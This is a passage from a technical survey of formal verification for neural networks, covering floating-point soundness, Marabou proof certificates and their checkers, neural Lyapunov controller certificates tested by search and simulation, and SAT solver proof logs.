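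The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It also fails to certify some inputs that the old one certified. In an earlier version of the paper, the share of certified test images fell from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST and from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Before deployment, a user can reduce this loss by also running the network on x in 64-bit arithmetic, which measures most of the rounding error at x instead of assuming the worst case. In the later version, this recovers most of the loss on CIFAR-10. The certifier in the earlier version could not certify any standard test image for 16-bit networks.

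Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate, unverified Python program. The theory also assumes that the hardware rounds each operation individually to the nearest number it can represent. Some accelerators merge operations or use other formats, so the guarantee covers one standard way of running a network and doesn't establish practical soundness on arbitrary hardware.

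*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) calls wide error allowances, exact arithmetic and heavily simplified number formats far too inefficient to be practical remedies. That seems too strong for the fully connected networks that Murray tested, though it may hold for larger ones. Jia and Rinard are more hopeful about simplified formats. If a network uses only whole numbers that fit its format, its sums are the same in any order. Sound and complete verifiers also already exist for networks whose weights take just two values.

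### Verifying the network's code

Another remedy is to verify the program that will actually run. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) translated networks and their components into C and checked the code with eight general-purpose software verifiers, which model floating-point arithmetic at the bit level.

One of their examples shows what such tools can detect. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, is x / (1 + |x|), and in exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, as anyone with a C compiler can check, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the larger input takes it just past 16, where the gaps between 32-bit numbers double, and the denominator rounds up by enough to outweigh the increase in the numerator.

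The benchmark has 912 cases, and Manino and colleagues gave each tool 15 minutes per case. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Only one tool, PeSCo, reported unsafe code as safe, in 10 cases. Network size was a greater limitation than wrong answers. On the 331 cases taken from a neural network verification competition, only one tool reached any verdicts, solving 80, even though these networks have at most a few hundred neurons.

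Cases with known answers were also a useful check on the verifiers. An earlier version of the benchmark exposed a previously unnoticed bug in ESBMC, a verifier that Manino and colleagues help to develop. The bug was in a proof method unrelated to neural networks. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers on the current benchmark, and the 2024 version gave none.

The competition verifiers had analysed idealised networks, so their verdicts might not hold for the C code. Manino and colleagues checked 208 cases with an "unsafe" verdict by running the C code on the inputs that the verifiers had supplied as counterexamples. In 2 cases, none of the inputs caused a violation, so they dropped both cases from the benchmark. They had to trust the verdicts in the 125 "safe" cases, which came with no input to run.

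## Neural network proofs re-checked by a small program

Those 125 "safe" verdicts came with nothing to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) extended the neural network verifier Marabou so that when it reports that no violation exists, it also outputs a proof that a much simpler program can check.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive ("on") and 0 otherwise ("off"). Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a violation is a solution to a set of linear equations and inequalities. Marabou searches for such a solution. If the linear constraints alone don't show whether one exists, it picks a ReLU unit, treats on and off as separate cases, and continues until it finds a violation or shows that the constraints in every case contradict each other.

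### Adding constraints until they contradict each other

A Farkas certificate shows that a case contradicts itself. Take these constraints:

```
x + y <= 1
   -x <= -0.6
   -y <= -0.5
```

With multipliers 1, 1 and 1, the three constraints add up to 0 ≤ −0.1, so no x and y satisfy all three. In general, for constraints Av ≤ b, the certificate is a vector w of nonnegative multipliers such that wᵀA = 0 and wᵀb < 0. Any solution v would give 0 = wᵀAv ≤ wᵀb < 0, which is impossible. The multipliers cannot be negative because a negative multiplier would reverse its inequality.

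If the solver's rounding errors turn the second multiplier into 1.01, the sum becomes −0.01x ≤ −0.106. The leftover term −0.01x is called a residue. The inequality is now equivalent to x ≥ 10.6, which is not a contradiction. A checker that has these multipliers and no upper bound on x must reject the certificate, even though the three constraints do contradict each other.

If the problem also contains the bound x ≤ 1, the checker can accept the proof. The term −0.01x is then at least −0.01, so it cannot be −0.106 or less. Equivalently, adding 0.01 times the bound cancels the x term and leaves the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.096. This works only for upper bounds below 10.6.

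A checker cannot safely ignore a residue just because it is small. The constraint −10⁻⁹x ≤ −1 has a solution at x = 10⁹, but a checker that treats the coefficient as zero gets 0 ≤ −1 and accepts a false contradiction.

Marabou's certificates use bounds in this way, since every variable in a typical query has them. Isac and colleagues write the network as equations Av = 0 with bounds l ≤ v ≤ u. The multipliers in w can have either sign, because an equation still holds when multiplied by a negative number. The checker computes wᵀA, finds the largest value of wᵀAv within the bounds, and accepts if that value is negative, since the equations require wᵀAv to be 0. A small error in w usually changes the largest value only slightly.

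### A proof tree for two ReLU units

Isac and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs and two ReLU units:

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂)

The query asks for an input with 2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 that makes y lie between 0.25 and 0.5. There is none, because b₂ is never positive and y is therefore always 0. In slightly simplified form, the proof is this tree:

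```
first unit off (b1 <= 0, f1 = 0)
    b1 - x1 + x2 must be 0, but is at most 0 - 2 + 1 = -1
first unit on (b1 >= 0, f1 = b1)
    second unit off (b2 <= 0, y = 0)
        y must be at least 0.25, but is 0
    second unit on (b2 >= 0, y = b2)
        -2*x1 + 2*x2 - b2 must be 0, but is at most -4 + 2 - 0 = -2
```

The last combination comes from multiplying x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 by −2, −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0 by 1 and b₁ − f₁ = 0 by −2, then adding the results. Marabou collects these multipliers as it narrows the bounds. From x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1 it derives b₁ ≥ 1, then f₁ ≥ 1, then b₂ ≤ −2, which contradicts b₂ ≥ 0. For each variable, Marabou keeps one vector that justifies the current lower bound and another for the upper bound, and updates them whenever a bound changes. A run can narrow bounds many thousands of times, so storing a separate proof for every step would take far more memory.

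Some bounds follow from the ReLU rule rather than from adding equations. For example, a ReLU unit's output is never less than its input, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too. The proof records such a step as a lemma, along with the rule it used and the multipliers that justify the output's bound of 5. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

The program checks a proof by walking through its tree. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU unit in the query. Without this test, a proof could leave out the "on" case and still have a valid contradiction at every leaf. At the leaves, the program only multiplies, adds and compares.

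The tree can be huge, because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of ReLU units. If a method always produced short proofs of safety, then NP would equal coNP, which would settle a major open question in complexity theory.

### Results on 1.46 million leaves

Isac and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One of its standard properties is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

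With four properties per network, there were 180 queries, and Marabou reported "no violation" for 113 of them. The 113 proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. The check failed at 77 leaves, roughly one in 19,000, spread over 16 queries. Most of these queries had only a few failures, but one had many, and Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical problems in the query itself were the cause. A proof is incomplete if even one leaf fails, so 14% of the proofs were incomplete.

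All 77 failures came from faulty certificates for correct verdicts. Isac and colleagues passed the constraints at each failed leaf to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed every contradiction in under 20 seconds, so it could repair the gaps in the certificates. Such solvers are far too slow for whole networks, but a leaf is a much smaller problem.

Producing the proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the queries. Isac and colleagues had switched off some of Marabou's bound-narrowing features because these could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7% probably leaves out any resulting slowdown. They kept the preprocessing step, which simplifies a query before the search begins. The proof starts after that step, so checking it would not catch a preprocessing error.

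### Why the C++ checker was not enough

The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. It is simpler than Marabou and easier to inspect, but it can make the same kind of rounding errors. If very large numbers cancel at a leaf, rounding can turn a positive maximum negative, and the checker then accepts a false contradiction.

Ordinary networks are unlikely to contain such large numbers, but someone who supplies a network can add them deliberately, as Zombori and colleagues showed by hiding a switch in a classifier. The C++ code could also contain ordinary bugs, since nobody had proved it correct. Users had to trust this second unverified program instead of Marabou's search.

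Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, began to replace it with a checker written in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a theorem prover. Imandra computes with exact numbers of any length, and its users can prove theorems about the program they run without writing a separate mathematical model of it.

### What the Imandra checker proves and costs

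Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) completed the main proof in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. Their theorem says that if the checker accepts a proof tree, no values satisfy the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at its root. The argument has two parts:

- A valid certificate at a leaf rules out every solution there. This is the easy half of Farkas' lemma. The harder half says that contradictory constraints always have a certificate, and the theorem doesn't need it. If Marabou fails to find a certificate, the checker has nothing to accept.
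- Any solution at a split is also a solution in one of its two branches, because every ReLU unit is either on or off.

If the root had a solution, one could therefore follow it down the tree to some leaf, where the certificate rules it out.

The tests used a network that predicts vehicle collisions and a set of queries about a robot's navigation controller. The times are averages per query.

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
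|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's solving time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| C++ checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker took nearly five times as long as Marabou took to solve the query, and roughly 900 to 8,000 times as long as the C++ checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists, both of which make proofs about the code easier. The 2023 version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker on ACAS Xu proofs, though it finished each one in under 40 minutes.

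Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so exact arithmetic caught nothing that the C++ program had missed. This is only mild evidence in favour of the C++ program, because the networks were small and nobody had built them to deceive. The tests also excluded 50 proofs of 5 MB or more, and long proofs give rounding errors more chances to affect the result. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues describe neural network proofs as often extremely large, which limits their use.

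The theorem also leaves out the ReLU lemmas. The Imandra program includes code to check them, but Desmartin and colleagues had not yet proved that code sound. They also turned the lemmas off in Marabou for the tests. This is a serious gap because Marabou relies on these lemmas to handle larger networks.

### Certificates written in exact fractions

Marabou's proofs have their own format. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, December 2025) proposed certificates that any verifier could export, with every constraint and multiplier written using fractions. One checking procedure, CheckFarkas, tests that no multiplier is negative, that the left sides cancel exactly, and that the right sides add up to a negative number.

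CheckFarkas rejects any residue, however small. In the three-constraint example, it rejects the multipliers 1, 1.01 and 1, but accepts them if the list also contains x ≤ 1 with multiplier 0.01. The program that exports the certificate must therefore make this repair, which keeps the checker simple. Converting a solver's decimals to fractions is not enough, because the fractions reproduce the solver's errors exactly.

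A second procedure, CheckEntail, verifies that one inequality follows from others. This is useful for bounds that a verifier derives along the way. Take two units with outputs z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − ¾) and z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − ¾), where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Over that range, each output is at most a quarter of its input, so a verifier can use these constraints:

| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
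| x₁ ≤ 1 | ¼ |
| x₂ ≤ 1 | ¼ |
| z₁ − ¼x₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| z₂ − ¼x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 |

Multiplying and adding gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ ½, without splitting either unit into cases. A Farkas certificate can't prove this exact bound, because it would have to refute z₁ + z₂ > ½, and the format doesn't allow strict inequalities. Gokavarapu's certificate refutes z₁ + z₂ ≥ 7/12 instead, so it doesn't rule out values between ½ and 7/12.

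CheckEntail takes the four constraints as given. A separate check must confirm that the last two follow from the ReLU rule and from correct bounds on the ReLU's input.

Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among constraints on d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The example with x and y has two variables and uses the maximum of three multipliers. The bound limits the size of each leaf's certificate, but not the number of leaves.

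The companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, proves that valid certificates at all the leaves of the tree, together with a record of the splits, establish safety over the whole input region. It also attaches the relevant on/off assumptions to each certificate. If a contradiction depends only on unit 3 being on and unit 8 being off, the verifier can skip that combination in the rest of its search of the same region. Both papers are theoretical. Gokavarapu gives small worked examples, and the companion paper outlines a plan for tests on standard benchmarks.

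Verifiers such as MIPVerify describe each uncertain ReLU unit with a variable that must be 0 or 1, so their proofs also need rules about whole numbers. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2017) introduced VIPR, a file format with such rules. A VIPR file writes a proof tree as an ordered list of derived constraints, each with a reason that a checker can confirm in exact arithmetic. A constraint can be a weighted sum of earlier ones. It can also come from rounding, so if δ is a whole number and δ ≥ 0.3, then δ ≥ 1. For a case split, the proof assumes δ ≤ 0 and derives a contradiction, does the same for δ ≥ 1, and then drops both assumptions.

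### What users still have to trust

The Imandra theorem begins with the equations and bounds at the root of the tree, which come from the proof file that Marabou writes. If Marabou misreads a weight, the file can contain a valid proof about a different network. The procedure that Isac and colleagues describe first compares the root with the original query, but this catches a misread weight only if the checker reads the network file with separate code.

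Most verifiers load networks in the ONNX format and properties in the VNN-LIB format, and according to Cordeiro and colleagues, neither format has a formally defined meaning. The ONNX documentation for convolution, a basic operation in image networks, contains little more than the statement that it takes an input and a filter and computes the output. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently, and nobody can prove a parser correct without a definition of what the file means.

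Users can also make mistakes when they write the property. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation, so users have to negate the property they want to prove. Suppose the property is that an image of a 7 always gets its highest score for "7". A violation means that at least one of the other nine digits scores as high. A user who writes that all nine must score as high describes a much rarer event, and Marabou could correctly prove that event impossible for a network that often mistakes the 7 for a 1. Such mistakes are hard to spot because a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can fill a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

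The encoding of the network can also exclude real behaviour. In the 0-or-1 encoding, a unit's output z satisfies z ≤ uδ, where u is an upper bound on the unit's input and δ is the 0-or-1 variable. If the input can reach 3 but an earlier step wrongly set u to 2, the constraints rule out z = 3, and any violation that requires it, before the proof begins. Checking an entailment certificate for u would expose this error.

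These proofs treat the network as computing with real numbers, so even the Imandra checker's guarantee does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

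## Certified neural controllers tested by search and simulation

A neural controller repeatedly reads the state of a machine, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt, and sets the motors, which changes the next state it reads. Its certificate therefore covers whole runs of the machine. Engineers can test the certificate by simulating some of those runs or by searching for a state where its conditions fail.

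### What the certificate claims

Suppose the controller should bring the machine to a target state, by convention x = 0. A neural Lyapunov certificate consists of a Lyapunov function V, often itself a neural network, and a number c. The certified region is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. At every state in this region except the target, V must be positive and must decrease as the machine moves. The decrease condition is V(next state) < V(x) if the machine moves in discrete steps, and dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 if it moves in continuous time, where f(x) is the rate at which the state changes under the controller.

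A trajectory that starts in the region cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c. If V is continuous and the region is bounded, the steady decrease in V also makes every such trajectory converge to the target.

For the one-variable system dx/dt = x³ + u with the controller u = −x, the function V = x² has derivative dV/dt = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 and not zero. The region V ≤ c is therefore valid for any positive c below 1. If the state starts above 1 or below −1, it diverges.

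Verifiers usually check a box of states, and the region has to fit inside it. Suppose V = x² + 4y² falls everywhere in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The state (0.9, 0.9) has V = 4.05, and it could still move to (1.5, 0.5), where V is lower, at 3.25, but which is outside the square the verifier checked. The region V < 1 avoids this problem in continuous time, because V is at least 1 all along the square's edge. A machine that moves in discrete steps could still jump over the edge to a state where V happens to be low. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore also requires the next state to stay in the box.

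A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at every starting state, positive at every unsafe state, and decreasing along trajectories wherever B = 0. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 therefore never reaches an unsafe state, though it may not converge. The tests below also work for barriers, which fail if B becomes positive along such a trajectory.

### Gradient search, roll-outs and replay

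A gradient search looks for a state where V fails to fall:

1. Pick many random states in the region.
2. At each one, compute dV/dt and the direction in which it increases fastest.
3. Move the state a short way in that direction, and put it back in the region if it has left.
4. Repeat, and report any state where V rises.

Suppose someone wrongly claims the region from −1.1 to 1.1 for the one-variable machine. A search for points where V rises starts at x = 0.8, where dV/dt is −0.46. Steps of 0.2 times the gradient of dV/dt take it to 0.98 and then past the edge of the region. Moving the state back to the edge gives x = 1.1, where dV/dt is +0.51, so the claim is false. A search that starts at 0.3 finds nothing because it moves toward the target, where dV/dt approaches 0 but never becomes positive. The search succeeds only if it starts more than about 0.71 from the target. Those starting points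 make up 36% of the region, although V rises in only 9% of it.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) search for the largest value of min(dV/dt, V − c₁, c₂ − V). The value is positive only if V rises at a state where V lies between c₁ and c₂, so states very close to the target do not count.

A roll-out is a simulated run from a chosen starting state. Testers draw starting states at random from the region, often add some near its boundary, and check whether the state escapes, whether V ever rises, and whether the run reaches the target. A rise in V refutes the certificate even if the run converges. In that case, the controller may be fine and only the proof is wrong. An escape also refutes the claim about the region. Li and colleagues warn that large time steps can make converging trajectories appear not to converge, so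 it makes sense to repeat a failed run with smaller steps.

In counterexample replay, the tester first evaluates V and dV/dt at the state a solver reported, then runs the simulator from there. Replay on hardware can miss a violation that occupies a very small region of the state space, because the tester cannot start a real drone at exactly the reported position, speed and tilt.

### Why a violation reported by dReal may not be real

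Replay is especially useful with dReal, a solver that handles functions such as sine and tanh, which are common in models of machines and in neural networks. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) use dReal to search for a state that violates the Lyapunov conditions. If dReal returns "unsat", no such state exists. A result of "δ-sat" means only that some state violates a slightly stricter version of the conditions. To test whether the Lyapunov function V decreases, dReal searches for a state with dV/dt ≥ −δ instead of dV/dt ≥ 0, where δ is a small tolerance that the user sets.

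With δ = 0.01, dReal could report x = 0.05 as a violation for the one-variable machine. At that point dV/dt is about −0.005, so V is falling and the violation is spurious. A violation reported by dReal therefore needs a separate check, unlike a counterexample from Z3.

False alarms are hard to avoid near the target, because dV/dt approaches zero there. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude a small ball around the target. They used δ = 0.01 and a ball of radius 0.5 during training, and later rechecked the results with a radius of 0.1 or 0.2. For the one-variable machine, dV/dt at x = 0.1 is about −0.02, which is well outside the tolerance.

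Spurious violations do little harm in training. Chang and colleagues add every reported state to the training data, and the learner then checks whether the conditions fail there. When dReal returns a small box of suspect states, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, instead sample points around it and keep only those that break the conditions when evaluated directly.

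An "unsat" result from dReal is guaranteed only for the formula it is given. For two of their four systems, a ducted fan and a two-link robot, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions to avoid numerical problems in dReal. For those two systems, dReal therefore verified weaker conditions than the Lyapunov theorem requires.

### Searching during training

Chang and colleagues use the same kind of training loop as Fossil 2.0, but the learner adjusts the controller as well as V, starting from a standard linear controller. The loop ends when dReal returns "unsat", so dReal is both the search tool and the verifier. On all four systems, dReal took less than a tenth as long as the learning.

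Those controllers were simple, and dReal becomes much slower on larger ones. Yang and colleagues replaced it during training with gradient search, which runs on large batches of states at once. After training, they ran a verifier called α,β-CROWN. It bounds the output of a network over a whole box of states, and splits the box into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. The condition they verify is that every state in the box satisfies one of two alternatives:

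- V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and the next state is in the box.
- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the certified region.

Here κ is a fixed positive fraction, so V must shrink by at least that proportion at each step. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box, including parts that no certificate would cover. When Yang and colleagues tried that on a six-variable model of a quadrotor drone, gradient search kept finding violations, so they knew verification would fail without spending hours on it.

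With the new condition, verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for the quadrotor, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that had to estimate its state from a distance sensor. Yang and colleagues then simulated the certified quadrotor from various states in its region, and V decreased throughout the trajectories.

Those simulations are falsification after certification, which tests something different from the search during training. Training adjusts V to remove every counterexample that search finds, so running the same search again will probably find nothing, whether or not the certificate is valid. A later search is more informative if it uses another method, or more starting points and steps. It also has to cover the regions the verifier left out, such as the ball around the target.

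### Attacks followed by a final verifier

More recent work by Hu and colleagues follows the same pattern, but adds two search methods to gradient search. One trains a network to generate violating states, and the other moves a swarm of points toward the worst states found so far, without using gradients. When these searches find no violations, dReal checks everything outside a small ball around the target. Inside the ball, Hu and colleagues argue separately that the machine behaves almost like a linear one, which is easy to analyse. That argument needs an upper limit on how sharply the machine's equations curve, which they estimate from a dense sample of points. If the true maximum lies between the samples, the proof has a gap that dReal's check does not cover.

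Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use designs for V that are mostly positive by construction, which leaves only the fall in V to verify. After each round of training with gradient search, an optimization solver searches for the largest possible rise in V over each cell of the state space. They ran each of six designs five times on a pendulum and five times on a path-following car, and certified 59 of the 60 runs within the 15-minute limit. One design for the pendulum needed 9.4 rounds on average, so the solver usually rejected several versions before it accepted one. Some rejections may have been false alarms, because the solver uses approximate bounds on the machine's motion. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also exclude a small neighbourhood of the target and state that their method does not prove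 convergence to the target itself.

Li and colleagues apply three tests in order of increasing computation: roll-outs, gradient search, and α,β-CROWN. They extended the verifier to continuous time and added a search for real violations in any box it cannot settle. If the search finds one, the verifier shrinks the range of V under test to exclude that state. Boxes it has already proved remain valid, so it does not have to start again. Li and colleagues also handle the area around the target more carefully than by simply excluding it. If V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂, and no trajectory can leave through the edge of the box, then every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ and stays there.

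The table gives some of their verification times.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following car, stronger steering | 2 | 114 s | 3.8 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 10.9 hours | 3.9 s |
| Cart with a balancing pole | 4 | no answer | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | none reported | 58 hours |

The quadrotor result covers much less than the others. Li and colleagues verified only the states where V is between 0.2 and 0.20001. This proves that trajectories cannot leave the set V ≤ 0.2, but not that they converge. For larger machines, search and roll-outs were the only tests available.

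### Controllers that pass roll-outs but fail a search

Li and colleagues also tested controllers whose training stopped before the stage that removes violations. For the cart and the quadrotor, all of these controllers passed the roll-outs but failed the gradient search.

Their largest system, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, shows the same disagreement between simulation and search after full training. More than one million simulated trajectories all converged, but longer gradient searches with more starting points often still found violations. V may rise briefly at those states while the quadrotor still reaches the target, or some trajectories may fail but be too rare for random simulations to find. In either case, V is not a valid certificate for the region.

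Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, found a similar pattern for a pendulum and a quadrotor whose physical conditions change over time. They had no formal verifier for this problem, so they required that fewer than about 1% of the states found by a gradient attack violate the condition. In each system, about 1% of a million attacked states (roughly 10,000) violated it, and all of the million roll-outs from the estimated region converged. The condition requires V to fall at a minimum rate, so V may still be falling at some of the violating states. But a Lyapunov proof allows no exceptions, so Niloy and colleagues describe their results as empirical.

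### Published certificates with errors

Clear published cases of search or simulation refuting an accepted controller certificate are hard to find. One likely reason is that, before a certificate is published, training has already removed the violations a search can find. Later researchers found most of the errors below by reading or running the code.

Chang and colleagues report the result closest to a direct refutation. To compare with their own method, they took a pendulum certificate produced by sum-of-squares optimization, the technique used for polynomial invariants. The certificate passed the solver's complete check, but in their simulations many trajectories that start inside its region leave it. This cannot happen if V falls throughout a properly chosen region. The region might have been drawn wrongly, the simulation might have used a different controller, or one of the programs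 might contain a bug. Chang and colleagues treat the escapes as a weakness of the sum-of-squares method and do not trace the cause.

Li and colleagues found an error in Chang and colleagues' path-following example. A car that follows a circle has to keep steering even when it is on the path, but the released code forces the controller to output zero there. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's version, the car travels at 2 metres per second around a circle of radius 10 metres, and the correct steering input on the path is 0.1. With an input of zero, the car's heading would drift from the path's direction by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) per second. The target is therefore not a resting point, so the guarantee that the car converges to it is void.

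The controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released for a 2024 method have the same fault. Li and colleagues evaluated them at the target and found that none gave the required output. One gave 0.3733 and another gave −0.0633, but both should have given 0.

Excluding a ball around the target from verification can hide this kind of error. For example, a machine with dx/dt = 0.05 − x settles at 0.05 instead of the target, 0. With V = x², dV/dt = 2x(0.05 − x), which is positive only between 0 and 0.05, so a verifier that excludes every state within 0.1 of the target finds no violation. A roll-out that counts any state within 0.1 as having arrived also passes. Li and colleagues do not say whether the faulty controllers passed this way, but a single evaluation at the target exposes the fault. Newer designs prevent it by making the controller output N(x) − N(0) + u*, within the motor's limits, where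 N is the network and u* is the correct output at the target.

The cause was different in a 2023 certificate by Wu and colleagues for a six-variable model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft. They meant to check every state whose largest coordinate, ignoring signs, was between 0.1 and 1. Yang and colleagues found that the code applied the lower limit to the smallest coordinate instead. It therefore skipped every state with any coordinate within 0.1 of zero, and checked only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the box with coordinates between −1 and 1. The skipped states matter because an aircraft tipping from left to right normally passes through a tilt near zero.

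A search confined to the same region would have missed the same states, but roll-outs would have passed through them. A second verifier, α,β-CROWN, also verified the model when Yang and colleagues ran it on the reduced region to compare running times fairly. Wu and colleagues corrected the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to finish training on this aircraft. The published claim therefore has no valid certificate, although the original controller may still be stable.

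All of these tests can also miss errors. Roll-outs in a simulator that uses the verifier's equations cannot expose an error in those equations, and a search run at higher precision than the deployed controller can miss failures caused by rounding.

### How much clean runs can prove

Suppose a controller fails from a share p of its starting states. The chance that n independent random runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This limit is 0.3% for a thousand runs and three in a million for a million runs. At a failure rate of three in a million, a fleet of machines that made ten million starts would still have about 30 failures.

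The statistical bound on failures applies only to the conditions that the runs sampled. Niloy and colleagues' claim covers every permitted pattern of changing conditions, but their million roll-outs used only one pattern for each system, with many starting states, so the bound does not cover failures under the other patterns.

Repeated attempts weaken the bound, just as they make a pass from an imperfect verifier less reliable. If a developer trains new controllers until one passes, and each has a true failure rate of 3/n, there is a 64% chance that one of the first 20 passes.

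A small failure rate can also mean a wide area of failure when a machine has many state variables. Suppose the certified region is a ball, and the conditions fail inside a smaller ball with a tenth of its radius. With d state variables, the smaller ball fills 10⁻ᵈ of the region.

| State variables | Share of the region | Chance that 100,000 uniform samples all miss | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
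|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 300 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | 30,000 |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 90% | 3 million |
| 12 | 1 in a trillion | 99.99999% | 3 trillion |

The table counts single states, but a roll-out passes through many and can enter the violating ball after starting outside it. This improves the odds of hitting the ball if it lies on a common route to the target. If the ball lies near the boundary, few trajectories that start elsewhere will cross it, so the odds stay close to those in the table.

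Gradient search can need far fewer random starts than plain sampling because it can reach the violating ball from outside. Suppose, in six dimensions, that it succeeds from any start within half the region's radius of the ball's centre, and that all of those starts lie in the region. They fill 1/64 of it, so about 190 random starts give a 95% chance of finding the violation, compared with 3 million for plain sampling. For a real network, nobody knows in advance what fraction of starts will succeed. The fraction may be tiny if dV/dt is nearly flat around the violation, so even if a gradient search finds no violations, large ones may remain.

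## SAT solvers and program verifiers checked by proof logs, second tools and execution

Successful simulations cannot prove that a controller's certificate is valid. Three competitions for automated reasoning tools apply a stricter test, awarding points for many kinds of answer only if a second program accepts the tool's certificate. The SAT Competition made proofs mandatory in its main track in 2016, according to *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (2025). The hardware competition followed in 2024, and SV-COMP, a contest for program verifiers, has used second tools since 2015.

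Most entrants in the SAT Competition are conventional search programs. They are both learner and verifier, like the numerical optimizers that propose polynomial invariants. The competition now also has sub-tracks for AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers, which follow the same rules as the others, according to its *Competition Tracks*.

### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables can be true or false and looks for values that make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause must hold. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives this example, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

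1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Without clause 4, a solver could answer "satisfiable" and supply the values x = true and y = true, which anyone can check by substitution. Adding clause 4 leaves no values that work. A person can confirm this by trying all four combinations of two variables, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Engineers usually ask for values that make a design fail, so "unsatisfiable" means "safe", and, as with Z3, nobody can check that answer by substitution.

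A proof of unsatisfiability adds clauses that follow from earlier ones until it reaches the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so can never hold. The example needs two steps:

- Add clause 5, which is just x. To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 fails. So x must be true.
- Add clause 6, the empty clause. Clause 5 forces x to be true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 fails.

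This kind of check, called reverse unit propagation, only follows forced values until some clause fails. It never has to guess.

### From DRAT to LRAT

Solvers write such proofs to a file called a proof log. With x written as 1, y as 2, a minus sign for "not" and a 0 to end each list, the clauses and the proof look like this in the two main formats:

```
clauses      DRAT proof     LRAT proof
 1  2 0      1 0            5 1 0 1 2 0
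 1 -2 0      0              6 0 5 3 4 0
-1  2 0
-1 -2 0
```

DRAT lists only the new clauses, so a solver can easily support it by writing out each clause as it learns it. Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021), in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication*, report that DRAT became the competition's only supported format in 2014 because entrants had lost interest in the alternatives. But a DRAT checker has to search for the clauses that force each value. LRAT numbers the clauses and lists the ones to use, in order, so its checker doesn't have to search. The first LRAT line above means that clause 5 is x and that clauses 1 and 2 establish it.

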